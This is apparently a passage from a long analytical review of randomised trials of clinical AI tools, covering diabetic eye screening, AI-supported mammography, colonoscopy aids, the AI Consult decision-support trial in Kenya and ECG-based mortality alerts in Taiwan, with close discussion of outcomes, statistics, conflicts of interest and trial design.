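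The 40% figure measures only the specialists' time, not the clinic's total effort. Taking the photographs took about ten minutes per patient, or roughly 80 hours of operators' work over the AI days, not counting the time spent giving all patients eye drops. That is probably worthwhile in a city with few retina specialists.

#### What patients got out of it

The best argument that patients benefited is that the freed places went to people who presumably needed a specialist more than those the program sent home. On AI days specialists saw 695 people with diabetes who were not eligible for the program, compared with 421 on control days. These people had, for example, blurred vision, an earlier diagnosis of eye disease or past eye surgery.

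One weakness in this argument is that nearly all the additional patients were ineligible for the program. On control days, 54% of people with diabetes were eligible, so newcomers from the same queue should have included many eligible people. Yet the number of eligible patients per day rose only from 9.2 to 9.7, while the number of ineligible patients rose from 7.8 to 13.6. The article attributes the gain to ineligible patients filling the places, but it isn't clear why they filled nearly all of them.

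Specialists arranged 0.70 treatments for diabetic eye disease per control day and 0.61 per AI day (p = 0.53). There were fewer than 40 treatments in each group over the whole trial, too few to rule out a useful increase or a decrease. The trial offers no sign that freeing specialists' time led them to treat more people who are going blind.

Abramoff and colleagues also report that specialists' productivity, adjusted for patient complexity, rose by a factor of 2.65. A grader scored each participant's eyes from the photographs, with more points for worse disease. The adjusted figure seems to be the specialists' hourly pace multiplied by the average score of the participants they saw, or 1.12 × 2.80 on AI days and 1.12 × 1.06 on control days. Since the pace was the same, the factor of 2.65 reflects only a difference in which participants the specialists saw. It also goes further than the evidence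 supports, because the 2.80 comes from the 163 participants the program referred on AI days, and most of the 858 people with diabetes whom specialists saw on those days were not in the graded group.

Sending 331 people home helped only if they were healthy. Judged against the grader's reading, the program caught 93.9% of cases of disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 84.0% of healthy people (its specificity). Those rates imply that about 200 of the 959 participants with usable photographs had disease and that the program missed about 12 of them, perhaps six on AI days. The team told everyone it sent home to have a general eye exam after three months instead of the usual 12. About four in ten of the people the program flagged had no disease by the grader's reading, but they would have seen the specialist anyway on control days.

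#### Masking, ties and the registry record

Staff photographed every participant on every day, so patients could not tell on arrival whether it was an intervention day or a control day. Specialists did not learn the program's findings. Staff learned the day's assignment each morning, by email according to the article but from an opaque envelope according to *Bangladesh PRODUCTIVity in Eyecare Trial (B-PRODUCTIVE)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry description. Patients who went home without seeing a specialist must have suspected which kind of day it was, and specialists who saw one difficult case after another might have guessed too. Abramoff and colleagues argue that a specialist's guess would bias the results against the program, because specialists would spend longer with complex patients.

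The trial included only three specialists, all men at the same hospital, with an average of about five years in practice. With 105 clinic days, the difference between the two kinds of day is fairly certain for these three doctors, but the trial provides little evidence of how other doctors would respond. The result applies most easily to other walk-in clinics with long queues, which are common in low-income countries. The trial team notes that in the United States only emergency departments work that way.

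The principal investigator, Michael Abramoff, is the founder and executive chairman of Digital Diagnostics, which makes the program, according to a press release from Orbis (2023). Orbis, an eye charity, ran the trial with the company and the hospital. The company also trained the operators remotely. Its involvement doesn't change the counts in the table, but it is a good reason to want a second trial by people without a stake in the product.

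The trial's results went into the registry on 6 February 2024, 18 months after the last clinic day. The copy of the record by Syfrah (2022) lists two primary outcomes, visits by people with diabetes and visits by all patients, but the article treats the second as a secondary outcome. Both differences were significant (for all patients, 4.05 against 3.36 visits per hour), so the change does not affect the conclusions. The team also dropped a planned question about how much patients and specialists would pay for the program, on the recommendation of Bangladesh's Medical Research Council.

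### An eye exam on the spot or a referral

ACCESS, a trial known mainly from a January 2024 journal article, tested the same program in young people. People with diabetes should have regular eye checks starting a few years after diagnosis, or at diagnosis for type 2 diabetes. The check usually requires a separate appointment, and estimates of the share of young people who get the recommended exams range from 35% to 72%. For *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues recruited 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at two sites of the Johns Hopkins children's diabetes centre in Baltimore. None had had an eye exam in the previous six months.

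The trial randomly assigned 81 participants to have the AI exam during the same visit. The exam took five to ten minutes and required no eye drops. The other 83 were referred to an optometrist or ophthalmologist. A coordinator followed a script to explain to them why the exam mattered and gave them a guide to arranging one. This is more than usual care, so it should have made an advantage for the AI group harder to show.

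The primary outcome was the share of participants who completed an eye exam within six months. All 81 in the AI group did, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group, a difference of 78 percentage points (confidence interval 69 to 87). These figures exclude one participant who had joined another eye study by mistake. The team had planned for a much smaller difference, a rise from 60% to 80%.

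The large difference between the groups is partly due to the trial's design. The AI group had the exam minutes after agreeing to take part, while the referral group had to make an appointment and turn up for it. Photographing the referral group's eyes in the diabetes clinic would have closed most of the gap, even if a person had read the photographs a week later. Wolf and colleagues considered comparing the AI with photographs that specialists read remotely, but they chose referral because it is the standard of care. They recommend the comparison with remote reading for future studies. ACCESS therefore shows that offering the exam in the diabetes clinic gets more patients examined than a referral does, but it can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of having the camera there.

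The software does give an immediate result, which might persuade people to act on it. Of the 25 participants with an abnormal result, 16 (64%) saw an eye professional within six months. Wolf and colleagues report a significant difference between this and the 22% in the referral group, but the 64% includes only people who had just heard that they might have eye disease, while the 22% includes everyone referred for a routine check. Counting everyone in each group, 16 of 81 (20%) saw an eye professional after an AI exam and 18 of 82 (22%) did so after a referral. The program did not get more young people to an eye doctor, but it changed which ones went, which is the purpose of a screening test if it picks the right people.

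A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs found that the AI program had missed no cases, but put its specificity at 78.9%. With 25 abnormal results among 81 participants, that works out to 10 real cases and 15 false alarms. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Finds AI–Driven Eye Exams Increase Screening Rates for Youth with Diabetes* (2024) reported that 31% of the AI group had a result indicating disease, but did not mention the false alarms. By the specialist's reading, about 12% had the disease, which is within the 4% to 15% range that earlier research found in young people with diabetes. A false alarm is a modest harm, bringing a family a week of worry and an extra appointment, but three in five is a high share of alarms to be false.

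A specialist checked every photograph because the FDA had not cleared the program for people under 22. Some participants knew the program from an earlier study and may have been more willing to join. Abramoff is a co-author of this paper too. The US National Eye Institute and the charity Diabetes Research Connection paid for the trial.

The ACCESS results were posted on 2 November 2023, two months before the article appeared (Syfrah, 2021). ACCESS was a completed, randomised trial of AI with a clearly significant primary outcome, and its results were in the registry more than a year before Yan searched, but it is not one of Yan's seven trials. The filter for trials with an analysis plan may have removed it, or the search phrase may have missed it.

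### Mammograms and the cancers that screening misses

The most informative trial of image-reading AI so far took place in Sweden. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second catches cancers that the first overlooks. This takes a lot of radiologists' time, and Lund University notes that radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish team tested whether software could identify which mammograms need a second reader.

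*Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the trial's registry record, describes a trial in which a program called Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists see the score and the program's marks on suspicious spots. By default, they call back women in the riskiest 1%, unless the alarm is obviously false. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women and the nurses who took the images did not.

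If 90% of women's scans are read once and the rest twice, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% reduction. The trial measured a 44% reduction. The question was how fewer readings would affect safety.

#### The margin and the result

The team chose interval cancers as the primary outcome because counting the cancers that radiologists find does not show how many they miss. Interval cancers are breast cancers that screening did not find and that came to light before the next screening round or within two years. If the program sent too many mammograms to a single reader, interval cancers would rise. They are also closer to what matters to a patient than an error in months or a count of visits.

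This was a non-inferiority trial. Its registry record specified in advance that the trial would succeed if the rate of interval cancers with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the outcome for 105,934 women randomised between April 2021 and December 2022.

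| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| All cancers known after two years | about 8.0 | about 6.8 |
| Share of known cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

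The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the 1.20 limit set by the 20% margin, so AI-supported screening passed the test, but it would have failed with a 15% margin. The 20% margin allows about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, or one for every 2,800 or so. Whether 44% less reading justifies that possible increase is a judgement about the value of radiologists' time and what else they would do with it.

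ecancer, a news site for cancer specialists, reported that the method reduces breast cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The 12% is the point estimate, and the trial cannot tell it apart from no change at all (p = 0.41). In numbers of women it is a difference of about 11 among some 53,000 in each group. The registry record had also laid down a condition for calling AI superior, a rate both statistically and clinically significantly lower, and the trial didn't meet it.

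#### Where the extra cancers come from

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.031) that has drawn most of the attention. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers that came to light, so it can rise because screening finds more cancers or because fewer turn up later, as interval cancers. The table shows that the gain came mostly from screening, which found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000.

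The women were randomly assigned to the two groups, so about as many in each should have had cancer at the start. Yet after two years, doctors had diagnosed about 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. This means that most of the extra cancers AI helped to find would not have been diagnosed within two years without it. They may have been slower-growing cancers that the next round of screening would have caught. Some may never have caused harm, in which case finding them exposed healthy women to unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy, a problem known as overdiagnosis.

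In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel thinks the additional cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The argument has some force, because invasive cancers are more dangerous than in-situ ones, which have not left the milk ducts, and the gain in sensitivity held only for invasive cancers. But overdiagnosis could also produce more small cancers that have not spread. The next screening round would help to settle the question, because if AI merely finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group the next time.

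Gommers and colleagues also report fewer interval cancers of the worrying types in the AI group than in the control group: 75 against 89 were invasive, 38 against 48 were larger than two centimetres or more advanced, and 43 against 59 were outside the slow-growing luminal A subtype. These differences are encouraging, but the team presents them as descriptive, without significance tests, and the counts overlap heavily because a large invasive tumour appears in more than one of them.

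*Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports interim safety results from the same trial for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). They called back 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. When the analysis included all the women, the difference in cancers found had grown from 1.0 to 1.4 per 1,000.

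#### How far the result travels

Two readers examined each mammogram in the comparison group. This is the best ordinary practice in Europe, which makes the trial a stronger test than ACCESS. The result applies only to countries that read mammograms twice. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save, and the trial does not show whether adding AI to one reader would help.

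The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, compared that version with the newer 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 1.7 gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers the two versions were almost the same, at 45.0% and 44.5%. The newer version would therefore send fewer detectable cancers to a single reader, so the Swedish results, if anything, understate how well it would perform. But no trial has shown this in women coming for screening, and a future version could just as well be worse.

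Despite its size, the trial would not appear in a count like Yan's. Its registry record had no posted results in March 2024, when the study was still running. Syfrah (2021) reproduces an update from spring 2026, which marks the trial as completed and lists its three journal articles but gives no date for posted results. The record also states that the trial does not involve an FDA-regulated device, so US law probably does not require the Swedish team to post results. Only the article in *The Lancet* reports the primary outcome of this trial, the largest in the field.

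### Colonoscopy

*Augmentation or erosion?* identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as the two areas where randomised trials give the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors spot abnormalities. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and removes polyps, the small growths from which most bowel cancers develop. An AI detection aid analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it.

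The usual outcome in such trials is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, the type of polyp that can turn into cancer. This measure is convenient because a laboratory can confirm each adenoma within days and a trial needs hundreds or thousands of patients instead of a hundred thousand. Removing adenomas prevents some cancers, but most adenomas never become cancer, and the smallest are the least likely to. An aid that mainly helps doctors find tiny adenomas could therefore raise this share a good deal and prevent very few cancers, while more patients have tissue removed and return sooner for another colonoscopy.

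The doctor also knows whether the aid is switched on, and may search more carefully or more casually as a result. For colonoscopy, the equivalent of the Swedish trial's primary outcome would be the number of bowel cancers that appear in the years after an examination that found nothing. These cancers are rare, so a trial that counted them would need very many patients and years of follow-up.

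## Trials of AI that advises clinicians, and the part played by workflow

The eye program in Bangladesh could complete a visit on its own, but most medical AI only gives advice. For example, a program warns that a patient is getting worse or that a prescription looks wrong, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do. A trial of such a program tests the software and the people using it together. If the trial finds no difference, the advice may have been bad, clinicians may have ignored good advice, or they may have followed good advice that didn't help patients.

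### From advice to benefit

AI advice helps a patient only if the tool runs and spots the problem in time, the clinician sees the alert, agrees with it and acts on it, and the action is effective. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, who treats patients at a clinic in Nairobi, describes a case in which every step worked. She took a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose for a cold, but a yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

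The following example uses invented rates to show how much of an AI tool's potential benefit can be lost before it reaches patients. Suppose 10,000 patients visit a group of clinics and treatment fails for 200 of them (2%). Better care could have prevented half of those failures.

| Step | Share that gets through | Preventable failures still in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 |
| The tool runs and flags the problem in time | 80% | 80 |
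| The clinician sees the alert | 75% | 60 |
| The clinician agrees and acts | 50% | 30 |
| The action prevents the failure | 50% | 15 |

Every step succeeds at least half the time, yet the failure rate falls only from 2% to 1.85%. A trial would need about 263,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the first three steps worked perfectly, the tool would prevent 50 failures, and about 21,600 patients would be enough. The table does not count harm from wrong advice or the time clinicians lose to false alarms.

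Trials rarely report each step, and registry records are even less complete. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, argue that an alert counts as an interaction between a person and an AI if a clinician reads and rejects it, but not if nobody notices it. They asked two human reviewers and six language models to classify 15 trials from their registry records. The records often left unclear whether the human or the AI judged first and which oversaw the other. Someone reading a failed trial's registry record will therefore struggle to tell whether users never saw the AI's advice or rejected it, as they often did with the AI's insulin doses in the ABC4D trial.

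### AI Consult at 16 Kenyan clinics

The tool on Njeri's screen is AI Consult. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, runs it on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. As an officer fills in the electronic record, the program checks each section in the background and returns a colour, but the officer makes every decision. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red warns of a serious problem.

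Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's staff arrived at this design by trial and error. Clinicians had to press a button to consult the first version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. For the second version, the staff tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so the check now runs as soon as the clinician leaves a field. The staff added the green tick because clinicians were waiting in case a warning appeared.

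*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run from April to July 2025, that tested this second version. A statistician randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work with the same record system without it. Each patient belonged to the group of the officer who saw them.

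The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and pairs of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

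Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. The adjusted odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure in the two groups after allowing for differences between clinics and officers, was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13), so the difference was not statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues estimated the effect at between 13 fewer failures and one additional failure per 1,000 patients.

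#### More failures, but a ratio below one

The AI group had more treatment failures, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which suggests fewer. NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", a figure based on that ratio and not on the count. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the comparison group's, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

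| Treatment failures | Comparison group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic and worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjusting for clinic is therefore reasonable, and it was part of the trial's main analysis. But when adjustment reverses the direction of a result, the result depends on the adjustment being right. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI group, but some of that agreement comes from the statistical model, which pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them.

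#### What else changed, and the authors' explanation

The family physicians also graded the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and those of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, and running the language model cost four cents.

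Agweyu and colleagues explain the null result mainly by the rarity of failures. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team considered extending the trial but decided against it. They also point out that Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which leaves less for AI to correct, and that 14 days may be too short. In the case of Njeri's patient, for example, a missed heart defect might well have caused no trouble in that time.

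Some of these explanations could apply to almost any null result. The trial does rule out the large effect it was designed to detect, because its confidence interval excludes a halving. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

### The earlier study of the same tool

A year earlier, Korom and colleagues had reported much better results from a study of nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and OpenAI paid for it and helped with the analysis.

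The paper describes the earlier study as quality improvement, but its design was close to that of a randomised trial. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic, which avoided the uneven spread that complicated the later trial. The 108 doctors who graded the records did not know which group a visit belonged to.

The study's weakness is that the doctors graded only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the comparison group. A clinician who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer would look careless, and the tool corrects that omission. The largest improvement was in history-taking errors, which fell by 32%. Agreement between graders on whether a record contained an error was also only modestly better than chance.

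Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' own reports are also hard to interpret here. People whom graders judged to have received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than people who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they had got the medicines they came for.

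The two studies also ran back to back in the same clinics. The first ended on 18 April 2025 and the trial enrolled its first patient on 22 April. Penda employs a little over 100 clinical officers, and the first study included 106 clinicians and the trial 103, so most of them must have taken part in both. If the trial assigned clinicians to groups without regard to their group in the first study, about half of its comparison group had been using AI Consult until a few days before. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the program's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other. Clinicians who moved from the AI group to the trial's comparison group probably kept some of what they had learned, which made the difference between the trial's groups smaller. Agweyu and colleagues list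 informal exchange between colleagues among their limitations, but not this carryover from the first study.

### Heart tracings and messages to doctors

The second trial, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found a reduction in deaths, which is a rare result in this field. Researchers at the National Defense Medical Center in Taiwan developed a program that estimates how likely a patient is to die from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity that hospitals record routinely.

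The trial included 15,965 patients in the emergency departments and wards of two hospitals, under the care of 39 physicians. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, notes that the researchers randomised individual patients. Physicians could open a report with the program's risk estimate for each patient in the AI group. If the estimate was higher than that of 95% of people in a reference population, the physician also received a short message. Hospital patients are sicker than average, so about 10% of them exceeded this threshold.

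Within 90 days, 3.6% of the AI group and 4.3% of the comparison group died. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates over time, was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). If the groups were of equal size, the AI group of about 8,000 patients had about 56 fewer deaths, or one fewer for every 143 patients. The result is statistically significant by a small margin, since three or four more deaths in the AI group, added to the nearly 290 that occurred, would have raised the upper end of the interval to 1.

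The pattern of deaths makes the result more convincing than the margin alone. If the messages worked, the benefit should appear among patients whose tracings triggered one. The program also scored the comparison patients without telling anyone, so the researchers could compare high-risk patients in both groups. Among these patients the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). Insight's *Theory to Therapy* (2024) puts this at seven fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. With about 800 of them in each group, that again comes to 56 deaths, nearly the whole difference between the groups.

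How the messages saved lives is less clear. High-risk patients in the AI group received more intensive care. Lin, one of the investigators, says in the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023) that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, because doctors would have given the others intensive care without an alert. Deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2% of the high-risk patients, but that is only about 17 of the 56 deaths. Most of the apparent benefit was in deaths from other causes, which makes sense if the tracing shows how ill someone is in general. In the comparison group, a high score was also associated with more deaths from sepsis and cancer.

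Insight objects that the physicians knew which patients were in the AI group and could therefore have given them better care, whether or not those patients were really at higher risk. But an alert is meant to change what doctors do. It would be more useful to know whether the program picks the right patients or whether any prompt to look again would work as well. Sending sham alerts about randomly chosen patients would test this, although hospitals might reasonably refuse to send false warnings.

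The extra attention may also have taken care away from other patients. The same physicians treated both groups, and if one patient got the last intensive care bed because of an alert, a comparison patient may have gone without. If the comparison patient then died, the death would make the program look more effective. If so, a hospital that used the alert for everyone would benefit less than the trial suggests.

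*Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system* (Hsieh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the system costs $59,500 for each death averted, with an interval from a small saving to $385,950. The medical center has licensed the program to the computer maker Quanta, and many of the researchers may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

#### A later trial at the same hospital

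The trial closest to a replication tested a different alert. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied 13,631 inpatients at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei who were not under a heart specialist. Their program checks electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heartbeat, in which the heart's main chamber pumps out half or less of its blood with each beat. Doctors diagnosed this within 30 days in 1.5% of the AI group and 1.1% of the comparison group, a statistically significant difference in the primary outcome. Deaths within 30 days were almost the same (4.3% against 4.5%, hazard ratio 1.00, interval 0.84 to 1.17).

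Doctors can diagnose a weak heartbeat with an ultrasound scan of the heart. In the trial, they scanned only 231 of the 629 patients the program flagged in the AI group (37%), and 248 of the 583 patients it would have flagged in the comparison group (43%). Those scans found a weak heartbeat 79 times in the AI group and 50 times in the comparison group. The alert seems to have helped doctors choose whom to scan without making them scan more.

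This does not contradict the earlier trial, because a diagnosis of a weak heartbeat leads to long-term treatment and would hardly affect deaths within a month. But it means the evidence for a reduction in deaths comes from one trial, by the team that built the program. That was also the only trial in the systematic review to show a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

Tsai and colleagues assigned patients in an unusual way, by medical record number, apparently using a single digit. Before the trial, they drew lots once to divide the ten possible values between the groups. A doctor who worked out the pattern could tell a patient's group in advance, as with assignment by date of birth. But patients entered the trial through an ECG that the ward would usually have ordered anyway, so there was little opportunity for bias.

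### Spillover, and what it costs to prevent it

When an intervention spills over into the comparison group, it hides part of the tool's effect. Cluster randomisation is meant to avoid this. Spillover was possible in the ECG trials, but each alert concerns a particular patient, and clinicians learn little from it that applies to others. AI Consult gives feedback on habits, such as prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, so Agweyu's team randomised officers rather than patients.

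The price of cluster randomisation is a larger trial. The design effect gives the factor by which the number of patients has to grow:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per cluster. The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. It is 0 if one clinician's patients are no more alike in outcome than patients of different clinicians, and 1 if all of a clinician's patients have the same outcome. For example, an invented trial might have 2,000 patients and an ICC of 0.05.

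| Clinicians | Patients per clinician | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1.45 | 1,379 |
| 40 | 50 | 3.45 | 580 |
| 20 | 100 | 5.95 | 336 |

With 20 clinicians and this ICC, even a million patients would give no more information than 400 independent patients. Adding patients therefore soon stops helping, and only adding clinicians would improve the trial.

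The AI Consult trial was planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies an intracluster correlation (ICC) of about 0.006. At that ICC, its 9,347 patients gave about as much statistical information as 6,200 independent patients. If the true ICC was 0.02, they gave as much as about 3,400.

Whether cluster randomisation is worthwhile depends on how much of the benefit would otherwise spill over to comparison patients. If those patients receive a fraction s of the benefit, the measured effect shrinks to 1 − s of its true size, and an individually randomised trial needs 1 ÷ (1 − s)² times as many patients to detect it. With a design effect of 1.5, cluster randomisation needs fewer patients once s exceeds about 18%. It also avoids underestimating the effect because of spillover, a bias that adding patients cannot correct.

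Randomising officers did not stop all spillover, because the two groups worked in the same clinics. A clinician in the 2025 study reported that better notes among colleagues with AI Consult had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". A configuration error also switched the tool on for some officers in the comparison group, which affected 45 visits. In another 306 visits, officers from both groups saw the same patient, and the researchers excluded those visits. Assigning whole clinics would have prevented most of this, but there were only 16 clinics, and with the same ICC the design effect would have been above 4.

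### Training periods and software that changes

Korom and colleagues treated the first month of their study, which included about 40% of the visits, as an induction period and based their main results on the following seven weeks. Treatment errors were 12.7% lower with the tool in those seven weeks, compared with 4.3% lower in the first month, with an interval from 11.1% lower to 3.0% higher. The later figure is a fair estimate of what a trained team can achieve, but it leaves out the first month, which a clinic that buys the tool will also go through.

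Penda also changed the software during that month. After watching clinicians work and finding that responses came too slowly to be useful, its staff adjusted the thresholds for warnings and rewrote code. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the program issued several red alerts recommending oxygen, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain died in the comparison group, where the program ran silently and raised red alerts that nobody could see.

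Updating the software during a trial makes the result an average over several versions, but freezing it means the tested version may be out of date by publication. Agweyu's team kept the instructions and model settings unchanged. They date the model to May 2025, although enrolment began in April, so either the model changed in the first weeks or the date is wrong. They describe their result as a benchmark for its time and expect newer models to reason better.

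### Poor implementation or little benefit?

People who believe in a tool often blame a null result on how clinicians used it, and in AI Consult's case there is some evidence for this. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of their decisions unjustified, so it must have faulted many of the partial responses too. A better language model would do little about this, since it would mainly improve advice that was already good.

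The 2025 study suggests that clinicians can respond better to the warnings. At first, they left the last warning red in 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not they could see the warnings. Penda then appointed champions at each clinic, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The trial offered no such incentives. Its typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool spent 16.4 minutes per visit and the others 13.0. The trial's clinicians may have engaged with the tool less, or clinics may be unable to spare the time. Three more minutes per patient would mean fewer patients seen in a place as crowded as the Bangladeshi eye clinic.

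But Penda did not randomise the coaching. The tool also became faster in the same weeks, and the confidence intervals for the error reduction before and after the coaching overlap. More importantly, fewer errors need not mean fewer treatment failures. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that graders found a treatment error in about 57% of the comparison group's visits. In the trial, treatment failed in about 2%. Most errors that a doctor finds in the record evidently do no harm within two weeks, so removing one error in eight will barely change the failure rate, however closely clinicians follow the advice.

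Officers' prescriptions and diagnoses also changed less than their notes did. Among patients with a fever, the decision on antibiotics was right for 42% of the AI group and 46% of the comparison group. New diagnoses of high blood pressure and of malnutrition in children were about as common in both groups. These subgroups are too small to rule out a useful improvement, but there is no sign of one. Little measurable benefit is therefore a better explanation of AI Consult's null result than poor uptake, which probably made a small effect smaller. Clinics with weaker standards than Penda's might gain more. According to a University of Birmingham statement on the trial, researchers still need to test whether the findings apply in richer countries, where care is already good.

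AI advice also made little difference in a trial conducted away from the busy clinic. The trial, included in the systematic review, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it.

The Taiwanese alert had much more to prevent, because more than one in five of the comparison patients it would have flagged died within 90 days. A doctor who believed the alert could also do something specific, such as arrange intensive care. Another alert in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* had the same advantage. It notified emergency doctors that an ECG showed a major heart attack, and the median time from arrival to reopening the blocked artery fell from 96 minutes to 82. This is a process outcome, but delay in reopening the artery is known to matter.

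Hospitals can also automate some of the steps that staff would otherwise take. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation of a system that automatically calls the hospital's emergency team when a patient's risk score rises. Calls to the team increased and deaths fell, but this is only an association, and other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

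A trial could separate the two explanations by assigning some clinicians the tool alone, some the tool with coaching, and some neither. If coaching led clinicians to act on more alerts but patients did no better, poor implementation would no longer be a good explanation. Such a trial would have to be very large in primary care, where failures are rare. Mateen's estimate of 139,000 people was for two groups, and a third group of the same size would bring the total to more than 200,000.

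## Trials of AI that adjusts insulin doses and pain care

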